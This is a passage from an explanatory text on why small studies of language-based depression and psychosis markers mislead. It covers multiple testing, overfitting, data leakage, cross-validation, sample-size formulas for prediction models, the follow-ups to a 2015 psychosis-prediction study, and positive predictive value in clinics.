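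## Why small samples mislead when there are many features

Like the Romanian study, many studies of language scores have few people and many features, because interviewing another patient takes hours while computing another feature takes a moment. That combination makes it easy to find relationships that don't exist.

Suppose a clinic records 40 patients, gives each the PHQ-9 and computes 100 features from each transcript. Suppose also that none of the features is related to depression. Researchers correlate each feature with the questionnaire score and call a correlation significant if *p* is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

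### One hundred tests

With 100 tests, the researchers should expect 100 × 0.05, or 5, significant correlations. If the features are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The strongest of the 100 correlations will typically be about 0.42, positive or negative. The blog study described earlier reported 0.42 for its strongest feature, and the width of its interval suggests a sample not much larger than 40. The blog result may still be real, but a search through 100 useless features would find a correlation that strong about half the time.

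Real features overlap. For example, LIWC counts "I" as a first-person singular pronoun, as a pronoun and as a function word. The average number of false results is still five, but they tend to occur together, so one study might get none and another a dozen. If all three categories that contain "I" are significant, they may seem to confirm each other, but they largely reflect the same chance result.

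### Why significant correlations are too large

Suppose one feature really correlates with the PHQ-9 at 0.13, the pooled figure for the word "I". With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, so any significant estimate would be more than twice the size of the true correlation.

If 100 clinics ran this study, about 12 would get a significant result for that feature (a *power* of 12%). The significant correlations would average about 0.38 in size, nearly three times the true value. If only those 12 clinics published, readers would conclude that the link was fairly strong.

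A single correlation from 40 people is also very imprecise. The 95% interval around an observed 0.30 runs from about −0.01 to 0.56. That range includes no correlation, the weak correlation found for "I", and correlations stronger than those found for most language scores in ordinary conversation.

Weak effects are also hard to tell apart from false positives. If 10 of the 100 features truly correlate at 0.13 and the other 90 don't correlate at all, the researchers should expect about 1.2 real findings and 4.5 false ones, so roughly four in five of their significant results would be wrong.

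### What corrections cost

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 100 features, *p* has to be below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false result to about 5%, but a correlation from 40 people then has to reach about 0.53 to be significant. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 falls from 47% to 5%, and if it is detected, the sample exaggerates its size even more than before.

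The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It is designed to keep false findings to an average of 5% of those a study reports. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.0010, the third with 0.0015 and so on. They accept every feature up to and including the last one whose *p*-value is below its limit. If the four smallest values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0013 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05, this procedure accepts three features and Bonferroni accepts one. When only one feature is real, the two methods are almost equally strict.

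In *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*, Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026) compared 51 language measures in German speakers (59 with psychosis, 20 healthy) and Russian speakers (31 with psychosis, 30 healthy). After a Bonferroni correction, each sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 1.05 standard deviations. The gap in "I" use that corresponds to a correlation of 0.13 is about a quarter as large. The team reported no *p*-values for the measures, called the study exploratory and did not combine the measures in a model because the samples were too small.

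A team that names one feature in advance, such as the word "I", and tests only that feature doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, so it is more likely to detect a real correlation. With 40 patients, however, it would still miss a true correlation of 0.13 about seven times out of eight.

### Models that fit noise

A prediction model combines features instead of testing them one by one. There is no list of 100 *p*-values to correct, but chance patterns cause just as much trouble. *Overfitting* is a model's learning of patterns in its training data that don't recur in new people. If researchers fit a weighted sum of *p* useless features to *n* people, the share of variation it explains in those same people is, on average,

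$$R^2 = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

In the 40 patients, a model with 10 useless features explains 26% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals, one with 20 explains 51%, and one with 39 reproduces every total exactly. In new patients, all three models would do worse than guessing the average total for everyone.

Yes-or-no labels are no harder to fit. If coin tosses decided which of 40 people were labeled depressed, a weighted sum of 19 features would have a 50% chance of being able to reproduce every label. With 39 features, it could always do so.

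Statisticians call this problem the *curse of dimensionality*. Suppose each feature is either low or high. Two features allow four combinations, three allow eight and ten allow 1,024. Forty patients can represent at most 40 of those 1,024 combinations, so at least 96% of them have no patients. With 100 features, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations.

In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) call the empty regions "blind spots". In their hypothetical example, a scientist uses the variety and information content of people's vocabulary to detect mild cognitive impairment. Two models classify the available people about equally well but draw the boundary in different places, so they give opposite answers for most of the blind spot. The scientist can't tell from the data which model is right. Biased recruitment also creates blind spots.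 The team cites a finding that 71% of the training data for digital health tools came from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Most modern software limits overfitting by penalising large weights, and a model with more features than patients can sometimes predict well. But researchers can tell whether it does only by testing it on people whose data were not used to build it.

### Tests that leak

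With 40 patients, few researchers can spare enough for a separate test group, so they usually use *cross-validation*. They might divide the patients into ten groups of four, fit the model to nine groups and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until each group has been the test group once. The result is trustworthy only if no information about the test patients reaches the model during fitting. If any does, the problem is called *data leakage*.

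A common form of data leakage is choosing features before splitting the data into training and test sets. Suppose 20 of the 40 patients are depressed, and the researchers use all 40 to pick the ten features that differ most between the groups. They then cross-validate a simple model that assigns each patient to the group with the closer average. By a rough calculation, the model will appear nearly 80% accurate even if all 100 features are useless, because the researchers used the test patients' data to choose the features. If they instead choose the features again in each round, using only the 36 training patients, accuracy falls to about 50%.

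Reducing the number of features is also safe if it is done without looking at the outcome. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* (2026) used factor analysis to pick representatives from 76 features of Japanese speech, ignoring who had schizophrenia. This avoids the leak, but a moderate sample still gives an imprecise estimate. With 104 patients and 101 healthy people, the AUC was 0.87, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.97.

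Another leak occurs when the same person's transcripts are in both the training and test data. Suppose each of the 40 patients has ten therapy sessions, and the researchers split the 400 transcripts at random. Nearly every test transcript then has others from the same patient in the training data. If one woman talks about her dogs every week and always scores about 18 on the PHQ-9, the model can learn to predict 18 when a transcript mentions dogs. If 80% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals is between patients, a model that only identified each speaker and predicted their average total would achieve a correlation of nearly 0.9, but it would be useless for a new patient. Researchers can prevent this leak by keeping all of a person's sessions on the same side of the split. The study still has only 40 patients, however many transcripts they provide.

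Researchers can also inflate a model's test score by using the test patients to choose its settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. The version that does best on those patients does so partly by chance. This may be why Burdisso and colleagues' graph network did much worse on interviews that were not used to choose its settings.

Luck can also inflate accuracy when researchers try many models and report the best. If 50 models classify 20 test patients by guessing independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right, an accuracy of at least 75%. Models fitted to the same data make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. But results from small test sets still vary widely. In a study of brain scans and depression that Berisha and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly drew training and test groups and tried 48 model setups. Accuracy ranged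 from 35% to 95% in test groups of 20 and from 51% to 79% in groups of 100.

*Nested cross-validation* protects against both problems. In each round, the researchers run a second cross-validation on the training patients alone, use it to choose features and settings, and then test the chosen model once on the patients they left out. The estimate is still imprecise in a small sample, but searching through many features and settings no longer inflates it.

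### Accuracy falls as samples grow

Readers usually can't see how many models a team tried. But if leaks and selective reporting are common, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues looked for this pattern in 77 studies that used speech to distinguish healthy people from people with dementia or milder cognitive problems (*Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, 2022). Their statistical analysis covered 59 classifiers.

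Reported accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual in statistical software, accuracy drops about 9 points each time the sample grows tenfold. For Alzheimer's disease, the fitted line gives 87% accuracy with 40 people and 78% with 400. Accuracy for other cognitive problems was 9 points lower but fell at a similar rate.

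This is the reverse of what should happen, since a properly trained model improves or stays the same as it gets more data. Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting and publication bias. Even careful teams may get widely varying results from small samples, and those with the highest accuracy are the most likely to publish. Reusing one dataset can have a similar effect, because each new team starts from methods that earlier teams found to work on it.

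Other factors could explain part of the trend. Large studies may include more patients with mild or ambiguous symptoms, who are harder to classify. When a paper reported several models, Berisha and colleagues used the one with the best average performance, which raises the figures more in small studies because their results vary more. The analysis can't separate these effects, but none of them would justify expecting a model to be as accurate in a clinic as it was in a small study.

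All of this evidence comes from dementia studies. The closest equivalent for depression and schizophrenia is an analysis of more than 200 brain-imaging studies, cited by Berisha and colleagues, which found the same decline for both. Like language analysis, brain scans provide far more features than there are patients, so depression scores based on language probably have the same problem. For psychosis, one well-known language result has had several follow-ups.

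### A perfect score from 34 people

*Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with 34 young people in New York who had early signs of psychosis. Over the next two and a half years, five of them developed a psychotic disorder. The team reported that three features of the original interviews predicted with 100% accuracy who would develop one: the lowest similarity in meaning between two consecutive phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and the use of words such as "which" and "that".

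Finding all five cases is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. The three features also came from a much larger set, which included several summaries of coherence (how closely consecutive phrases are related in meaning) and the frequency of every grammatical type of word. The team used the coherence measure that contributed most to the classification, and the paper doesn't describe repeating that choice for each test. Randomly relabelling the participants suggested that the result was unlikely to be chance, but this check kept the same three features, so it couldn't show how often a search through all the candidates would find three that worked by chance.

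The reported 100% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the method. The three features place each participant at a point in three-dimensional space. The classifier draws the smallest flat-sided solid that contains everyone who stayed well, and predicts psychosis for anyone outside it. To test it, the team left out one person at a time and redrew the solid around the remaining people who stayed well. But each corner of the solid is a person who stayed well, so leaving that person out shrinks the solid, and they fall outside it and get a false prediction of psychosis. A solid has at least four corners, so the procedure as described should make at least four mistakes, for an accuracy of at most 30 out of 34, or 88%. The published figure probably comes from the solid drawn around all 29 people who stayed well.

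Bedi and colleagues called their study a proof of principle and warned that accuracy might be lower in a larger, separate sample. Much of the same team then published *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018), which studied 59 high-risk young people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom developed psychosis. Their new model was 83% accurate in that group. This figure is probably too high, since 11 of the model's 14 features were included because they had differed between the outcome groups in the same 59 people.

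The team then applied the Los Angeles model to the original New York participants. It identified three of the five who became ill and wrongly flagged five of the 29 who did not, for an accuracy of 79%. The best model based on clinical ratings in 2015 had also classified 27 of these 34 people correctly, finding one fewer case and raising one fewer false alarm. At the time, the team had presented speech as clearly better than clinical ratings. The new test was also not fully independent, because the model's other three features had come from the New York study.

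Sentence length, one of the original predictors, did not predict psychosis in Los Angeles. Corcoran and colleagues suggest this was because the answers there were too short, averaging under 20 words. This is plausible, but it also means the follow-up tested a different set of features on a different kind of speech.

Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019), in *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, used two new features: how much meaning people packed into their sentences and how much they talked about voices and sounds. Accuracy was 93% in the 30 people used for training and 90% in 10 others, but nine correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of 56%. The transcripts came from interviews that assess early psychotic symptoms, so some of the talk about voices may have been answers to questions about hearing them. The use of words such as "which" did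 not significantly predict psychosis in this sample.

The table compares these results with a rule that predicts that nobody will become ill.

| Group | People | Became ill | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | 34 | 5 | 100% | 85% |
| Los Angeles, 2018 | 59 | 19 | 83% | 68% |
| New York, retested in 2018 | 34 | 5 | 79% | 85% |
| Atlanta, training group, 2019 | 30 | 7 | 93% | 77% |
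| Atlanta, test group, 2019 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 50% |

An accuracy of 79% means little with so few cases. In *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a review of 15 studies, Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026) still give the accuracy of such predictions as "79% to 100%", although they advise caution. Only three of the 15 studies specifically tested prediction, and they are the three described here.

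More careful analysis has produced weaker results. *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) used nested cross-validation on 45-second speeches by 41 high-risk people in Singapore, 12 of whom developed psychosis. None of its models predicted psychosis better than guessing. Two predicted who would recover from the high-risk state. The better of these had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.94, and it was the best of ten models. Coherence did not differ between people who developed psychosis and people who did not, though the speeches may have been too short to measure it.

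Coherence is also in doubt as a measure. In *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (2026), the average similarity between neighbouring words, a common measure of coherence, gave opposite results in English and Chinese. Stein and colleagues found that simple measures of how much people said, such as word count, matched or beat most of the more complex measures, including most coherence measures. Word count also distinguished people with depression from healthy people, so it may reflect illness in general.

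A much larger test is under way. Wannan, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)*, describe a plan to collect speech from about 2,000 high-risk people and follow them for two years. Even if only one in ten develops psychosis, there would be about 200 cases, compared with five in the original study. *Collecting language, speech acoustics, and facial expression to predict psychosis* (2025) reports the programme's early findings on differences between high-risk people and healthy volunteers, some of which appeared in two speaking tasks but not in a third.

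### Do pretrained language models avoid the problem?

Overfitting may not be limited to older methods, even though a language model such as GPT-OSS can rate a transcript without training on local patients.

This is right when researchers fix the whole configuration before seeing any outcomes. The model then cannot learn chance patterns in the 40 patients, so its result is no more inflated on average with 40 patients than with 4,000. A clinic with little data can reasonably prefer a fixed language-model rating to a model it fits itself.

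The argument doesn't apply to embeddings, even though they also come from pretrained models. An embedding often contains several hundred numbers, so researchers who fit weights to them have far more features than patients. The argument also doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which adjusts the network to the local data.

Even with a fixed rating from a pretrained model, a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If 12 of the 40 patients are depressed and the model finds nine of them, its sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%.

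Researchers also usually try more than one instruction. Suppose they test 20 on the 40 patients, and each would classify 70% of people correctly in the long run. If the errors are independent, the best instruction will typically appear about 84% accurate. If the errors correlate at 0.5, which is more realistic for one model with different wordings, the figure is about 80%. Choosing the best instruction this way fits it to the test patients, even though the model's weights don't change. The same happens when researchers use those patients to choose a threshold or compare example interviews for the instruction.

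Looking for a good instruction is sensible, because the AUCs of Lin's 880 configurations differed by far more than luck alone could explain. But researchers need to either choose the configuration with one group of patients and test it on another, which would leave perhaps 20 in each group here, or settle on it before they see the outcomes. They also need to report how many versions they tried, including informal attempts. Lin reported results for all 880, so readers can see how unusual the best one was.

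## How many people a study needs

Forty patients are too few for choosing among 100 features, but how many are enough depends on the study. Detecting a weak link between one feature and depression takes several hundred people, and building a model can take several thousand. A few hundred may be enough to test a finished model, if enough of them are depressed.

### Detecting one correlation

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, so that four in five studies of that size would detect a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a correlation of *r* takes about

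$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

people. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. For weak correlations, the expression under it is almost equal to *r*, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people.

| True correlation | People needed, one planned test | People needed, 100 tests with a Bonferroni correction |
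|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 780 | 1,860 |
| 0.13 | 460 | 1,100 |
| 0.20 | 190 | 460 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 200 |

The two pooled correlations for the word "I" were 0.13 and 0.10. A study of that word alone needs about 460 people to detect the first or about 780 to detect the second.

Measuring a correlation precisely takes more people than detecting it. With 460 people, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.13 runs from 0.04 to 0.22. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side takes about 1,540 people. Comparing correlations between groups also takes a large sample. To show that a score correlates more strongly with depression in one group (0.30) than in another (0.15), researchers need about 630 people in each.

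### Building a prediction model

An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme in new people, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, work out how many people keep this problem small. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more, their main criterion is

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

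Here *p* is the number of candidate parameters, meaning the weights the researchers consider fitting. It includes the weights for features they later drop, so a team that screens 100 features and keeps five has a *p* of 100.

*S* is the shrinkage factor, the number by which the fitted weights must be multiplied to give predictions of the right size in new people. Riley and colleagues recommend aiming for 0.9, which means the weights are only slightly too large.

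*R²* is the Cox-Snell value expected in new people. It extends the idea of variation explained to yes-or-no outcomes, but its maximum is below 1 and depends on how common the condition is. The maximum is 0.75 if half the people have the condition and 0.33 if 5% do. An *R²* of 0.15 is therefore better than it sounds. If 23% of patients score 10 or more, as in Chen and colleagues' primary care recordings, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

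The formula starts from a statistic called the likelihood ratio, *LR*, which measures how much better the model fits than one with no features. Each useless parameter adds about 1 to it by chance. The share of the fit that is not due to chance is therefore roughly

$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}$$

*LR* equals $-n\ln(1-R^2_{app})$, so it grows in proportion to the number of people, *n*. Here $R^2_{app}$ is the inflated value of *R²* in the training data, which is about $R^2/S$. Substituting these expressions and solving for *n* gives the criterion.

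With an *R²* of 0.15 and an *S* of 0.9, the denominator is 0.0182, so the study needs about 55 people per parameter. The table shows the totals for other values.

| Expected *R²* | 10 parameters | 90 parameters | 768 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,750 | 15,700 | 134,000 |
| 0.10 | 850 | 7,600 | 65,000 |
| 0.15 | 550 | 4,900 | 42,000 |
| 0.30 | 250 | 2,200 | 19,000 |

A model with ten LIWC percentages therefore needs about 550 people, and one with 90 needs about 4,900. If researchers have no earlier study from which to estimate *R²*, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming it is 15% of its maximum. In the primary care example that is about 0.10, which raises the two sample sizes to about 850 and 7,600.

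By the same formula, 40 people and ten parameters give an *S* of about 0.42, so the fitted weights would be more than twice as large as they should be.

Riley and colleagues add two criteria to the shrinkage criterion, and a study needs the largest of the three sample sizes. The first added criterion limits the gap between the model's apparent and real fit. It can require more people than the shrinkage criterion when researchers expect a strong model. In an example from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023), with 19 parameters and an expected *R²* of 0.356, the shrinkage criterion requires 378 people and this one requires 488. The second requires the study to estimate the overall share of cases to within 5 percentage points. That takes about 270 people if 23% are cases, even for a model with a single feature.

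Many researchers still use an older rule of ten cases per parameter. In two worked examples, Riley and colleagues' method required about 5 cases per parameter for one disease and 23 for another, so the older rule can set the number too high or too low.

The calculation is similar for a model that predicts the questionnaire total instead of a yes-or-no result, but *R²* is then the ordinary share of variance explained. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) also sets a minimum of 234 people plus one per parameter, so that the study can estimate the size of the model's errors.

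All these numbers are minimums. A study that is just large enough to meet the shrinkage criterion will meet its target on average, but many studies of that size will produce a more overfitted model than the target allows. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing a size at which at least 80% of studies would reach the target. One of their examples resembles depression screening, with 17 parameters, 25% cases and an AUC of 0.80. For this example, Riley and colleagues' shrinkage criterion gives roughly 650 people, while two programs that apply the 80% rule give 1,439 and 1,857.

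### Penalised models, embeddings and neural networks

The formula assumes ordinary regression with no penalty on large weights. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) describes such formulas as slightly conservative for the common penalised versions, ridge and LASSO. A penalised model may therefore need somewhat fewer people, but a fall from 4,900 to 200 is unlikely.

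If researchers enter an embedding directly, each of its numbers is a candidate parameter. Embeddings commonly have 768 numbers, which would require about 42,000 people at an *R²* of 0.15. In practice, researchers add a penalty or compress the embedding first. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces the 768 numbers with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation, without using the outcome.

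*Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP* (Ganesan, Matero and colleagues, 2021) tested how far to compress transformer embeddings. The two mental health tasks were predicting psychological adjustment from 11-year-olds' essays and suicide risk from Reddit posts. With 100 people in the training data, about 22 dimensions were enough to match the best result. With 500 or 1,000 people, 64 were enough.

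Under Riley and colleagues' criterion, a model with 22 parameters would need about 1,200 people, not 100. The numbers differ because Ganesan and colleagues looked for the compression that worked best with the people available, and the best model from 100 people can still be a poor one. Their results can help researchers choose the number of dimensions, but they don't show that 100 people are enough.

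Ganesan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did worse than fixed embeddings in small samples, but they tested this only for age and gender. With 500 people, the F1 score for gender was 0.60 after fine-tuning and 0.74 with fixed embeddings.

No simple formula gives the sample size needed for neural networks or other flexible methods. Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that such methods needed five to ten times as many people as logistic regression on average, with wide variation. Riley and colleagues cite simulations in which some of these methods were unstable even with more than 200 cases per feature. For a language-model rating with a fixed configuration, researchers only need enough people to test it.

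### Testing a finished model

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many participants have the condition, not the total number of participants.

| Cases in the test | 95% interval for sensitivity | Total people if 23% are cases | Total people if 5% are cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 87 | 400 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 217 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 435 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 870 | 4,000 |

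The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, so a test on 400 people with 20 cases measures sensitivity no more precisely than a test on 87 people with 20 cases. Specificity depends in the same way on the number of non-cases. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* therefore treats the smaller of the two groups as the effective sample size. Researchers can recruit extra cases to measure sensitivity more precisely, but a larger share of flags will then be correct than in an ordinary clinic.

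The AUC uses both cases and non-cases, but it is also imprecise when there are few cases. With 20 cases and 67 non-cases, the interval around an AUC of 0.77 runs from about 0.64 to 0.90. With ten times as many of each, it runs from 0.73 to 0.81.

Testing calibration usually takes even more people. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, calculate that testing a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves takes 9,835 people, because they expect only 1.8% of them, or 177, to have the problem. They need that many people to check whether the model's predictions are too extreme, and they expect this check to determine the sample size in most tests.

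### Sixty-five thousand recorded answers

These calculations rest on assumptions about the data, but one large study varied the sample size directly. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) used about 65,000 spoken answers, averaging about 180 words, to an app's questions about topics such as home life. Speakers filled in the PHQ-8 after answering. The team fine-tuned a language model on random sets of 200 to 51,000 answers, tested it on sets of 200 to 7,000, and repeated each combination 25 times to see how much the AUC varied.

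Results were noisy with fewer than about 2,000 training answers. They were also noisy with fewer than about 1,000 test answers, even when the training set was large. To keep the AUC within 2.5% of its average (about 0.68 to 0.72 for an average of 0.70), a model trained on 2,000 answers needed 7,000 test answers, while one trained on 20,000 needed 1,000. With 200 or 500 training answers, no test set in the study was large enough.

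The team worked for Ellipsis Health, which sells such tools and has a large private collection, so it benefits from the conclusion that small collections are inadequate. Outsiders can't check the result because the data are not public. But statistical theory predicts the general pattern, and the study probably understates the noise because every model used the same 7,000 extra answers to guide its training, which a small study would not have.

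The thresholds are also numbers of answers, and one person can give several. The 7,072 answers available for testing came from 1,499 people, so a random 1,000 of them would come from at most about 730 people. The training answers came from 6,579 people, so a random 2,000 would come from up to about 1,700. These thresholds apply to one kind of model and one kind of recording, so they are a better guide to how unstable a small study is than to the exact number another study needs.

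### Many sessions from few people

Studies that track patients often report hundreds of sessions from a few dozen people. Sessions with the same person resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a new person would. If *N* people have *m* sessions each, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the ICC. Suppose 20 patients have 40 sessions each and $\rho$ is 0.5. The 800 sessions are then worth about 39 separate people, and even endless sessions with the same 20 patients would be worth only 40.

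For a correlation across pooled sessions, $\rho$ is roughly the ICC of one measure multiplied by that of the other. Faust and colleagues' 751 therapy sessions came from 94 clients, or about eight each. Assuming an ICC of 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the language score, these sessions give about as much precision as single sessions from 200 people. The confidence interval for their correlation of −0.31 is then about −0.18 to −0.43. Treating every session as a separate person would give −0.24 to −0.37, which is too narrow.

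Repeated sessions are essential for a different purpose, finding out whether a score changes when a patient does. But the link may be strong in one patient and absent in another. Say that the correlation within a patient averages 0.30 and has a standard deviation of 0.30 between patients. The same 800 sessions then give very different precision:

| Design | 95% interval for the average within-person correlation |
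|---|---|
| 10 patients, 80 sessions each | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 80 patients, 10 sessions each | 0.21 to 0.39 |

More sessions give a more precise estimate of how the score behaves in those ten patients, but other patients may differ. If the average within-person correlation is only 0.15 and varies as much between patients, detecting it with 80% power takes about 80 people with eight sessions each, or about 35 people with 100 sessions each. A real study would probably need more, because mood and language both drift slowly and neighbouring sessions overlap.

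Rutowski and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for building models, short recordings of many speakers were more useful than long recordings of a few when total speaking time was the same. That result was for voice acoustics, but the formula gives the same reason to expect it for words. Shamsutdinova and colleagues warn that current sample-size software does not readily handle repeated or clustered data.

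### How much the remedies help

If a study can't recruit more people, the most helpful step is to choose fewer features in advance. Riley and colleagues recommend this over accepting more overfitting or assuming the model will perform better. In one of their examples, cutting the number of parameters from 25 to 12 reduces the required sample from 4,286 people to 2,057. This works only if researchers choose the features without using the outcomes of the people in the study.

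Dropping features may lose some real information, but it is usually worthwhile. Even if cutting 90 features to 10 lowers the expected *R²* from 0.15 to 0.10, the model needs about 850 people instead of 4,900.

Penalised models are sensible, but they can't make up for a very small sample. Researchers estimate the size of the penalty from the same few patients, so the estimate is imprecise. Riley and colleagues point out that the estimated penalty is typically too small when a model looks excellent by luck, which is when a strong penalty is most needed. LASSO also selects features by setting some weights to zero, and it might select different ones in another sample of the same size.

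Nested cross-validation can reduce the number of people a study needs. *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences* (Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta, 2023) compared it with three other methods on simulated data. In one of these, the single holdout, researchers split the data once and use the held-out part both to choose features and to report accuracy. This method overestimated accuracy and could require 50% more people to show that a model beats chance. Nested cross-validation gave an unbiased estimate of accuracy and was up to four times as likely to select the right features.

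Beating chance is a low standard, though. If half of 40 people are depressed, a model that classifies 26 of them correctly (65%) does significantly better than chance on a one-sided test. Nested cross-validation also can't show how well a model would do in a different clinic, since all the data come from one.

Preregistration is more convincing when it includes the finished model. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, propose that researchers experiment freely while building a model, then publish every weight and processing step before collecting the test data. Nobody can then adjust the model to fit the test data. They cite two models built on only 39 and 25 people that were still tested without bias this way.

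The same team also suggests deciding during the study how many participants to use for building the model and how many for testing it. Researchers could refit the model after every ten participants, then lock it when extra data stop improving it or when they need all the remaining participants for a conclusive test. The usual split of 80% for building and 20% for testing can leave too few people to test a weak model.

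*Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes a good example of a locked model. The researchers built the model on interviews with 1,437 people, registered it and then tested it on 346 new people. Its scores correlated with a questionnaire at 0.38, with an interval of about 0.29 to 0.47. Its AUC for a diagnosis was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for demographics and trauma exposure. The correlation is modest, but readers can be confident that it didn't come from choosing among models after seeing the test results.

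Pooling data across sites is often the only way to get enough cases, and it includes a wider range of people. But it adds less information than the same number of independent people would, because people at one site share an interviewer, a set of questions and transcription software. With 100 people from each of five sites and a $\rho$ of only 0.02, the 500 people estimate an average about as precisely as 170 independent people would.

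If one site in a pooled dataset supplies most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a model can also classify people by detecting their site rather than signs of illness. Researchers can check for this by leaving each site out of training in turn, testing the model on that site and reporting each result separately.

External validation is the only remedy here that tests a model in a setting its developers didn't use, though it doesn't improve the model. Gallitto and colleagues estimate that about 10% of predictive modelling studies include it. When Rutowski and colleagues tested their models on people from a retirement community, the AUC was lower than in the original population. Testing only on more people like those in the training data would not have revealed the drop.

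### What 30 to 50 people can show

A study of 40 people has 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.43, provided the researchers chose in advance which correlation to test. The correlation between use of "I" words and mental health is likely to be far smaller than that, but 0.43 is realistic for the correlation between a language model's rating and a trained person's rating of the same interview.

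Small studies are also useful for checking reliability. If 40 people each make two recordings and the ICC is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.89, which is enough to rule out a very unstable score. Small studies can also compare two configurations or two transcription systems on the same people, because differences between people largely cancel out. If changing the software reverses 8 of 40 decisions, the clinic has a serious problem, even though the exact reversal rate is uncertain.

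A study this size can also show that recording is practical, patients accept it and the transcripts are usable. It can produce a simple model for someone else to test, but the model's accuracy in the same 40 people is not a sound estimate of how it will perform in new people. It can't show that a feature is unrelated to depression, because an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.36.

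Testing someone else's finished model on 40 people, 20 of them depressed, can be informative if the model does badly. If a company advertises a sensitivity of 90% and the model finds only 10 of the 20 depressed patients, the 95% confidence interval is 30% to 70%, so the advertised figure doesn't hold in that clinic. If the model finds 18, the interval is 70% to 97%, and the model may still miss three in ten depressed patients.

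## What is needed before a score informs a clinical decision

When software flags a patient, the clinician needs to know how likely it is that the patient is depressed. Sensitivity and specificity don't answer this by themselves, because the answer also depends on how common depression is among the clinic's patients. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are depressed, the share of flags that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, is

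$$PPV = \frac{\text{sens}\times\pi}{\text{sens}\times\pi + (1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows the results for 1,000 patients when sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

| Share depressed | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Depressed people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 60 |
| 80% | 640 | 40 | 94% | 160 |

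In a general practice where 10% of patients are depressed, the software's flags for depression are wrong more than twice as often as they are right. In a clinic where 30% are depressed, about 63% of the same software's flags are right. The software would need a specificity of about 91% for half of its flags in the general practice to be right.

For example, about 80% of the users in the Ash chatbot study's test group had a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more, so flagging everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. In that group, 91% of the flags from Tieleman and colleagues' model were correct, but if the model kept its sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 64% in the general practice, only about 22% would be.

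A correct flag also provides no more information than the criterion measure. If the developers tested their software against the PHQ-9, a screening questionnaire, a correct flag means only that the patient would score 10 or more on it. A clinician would still have to find out whether the patient has depression.

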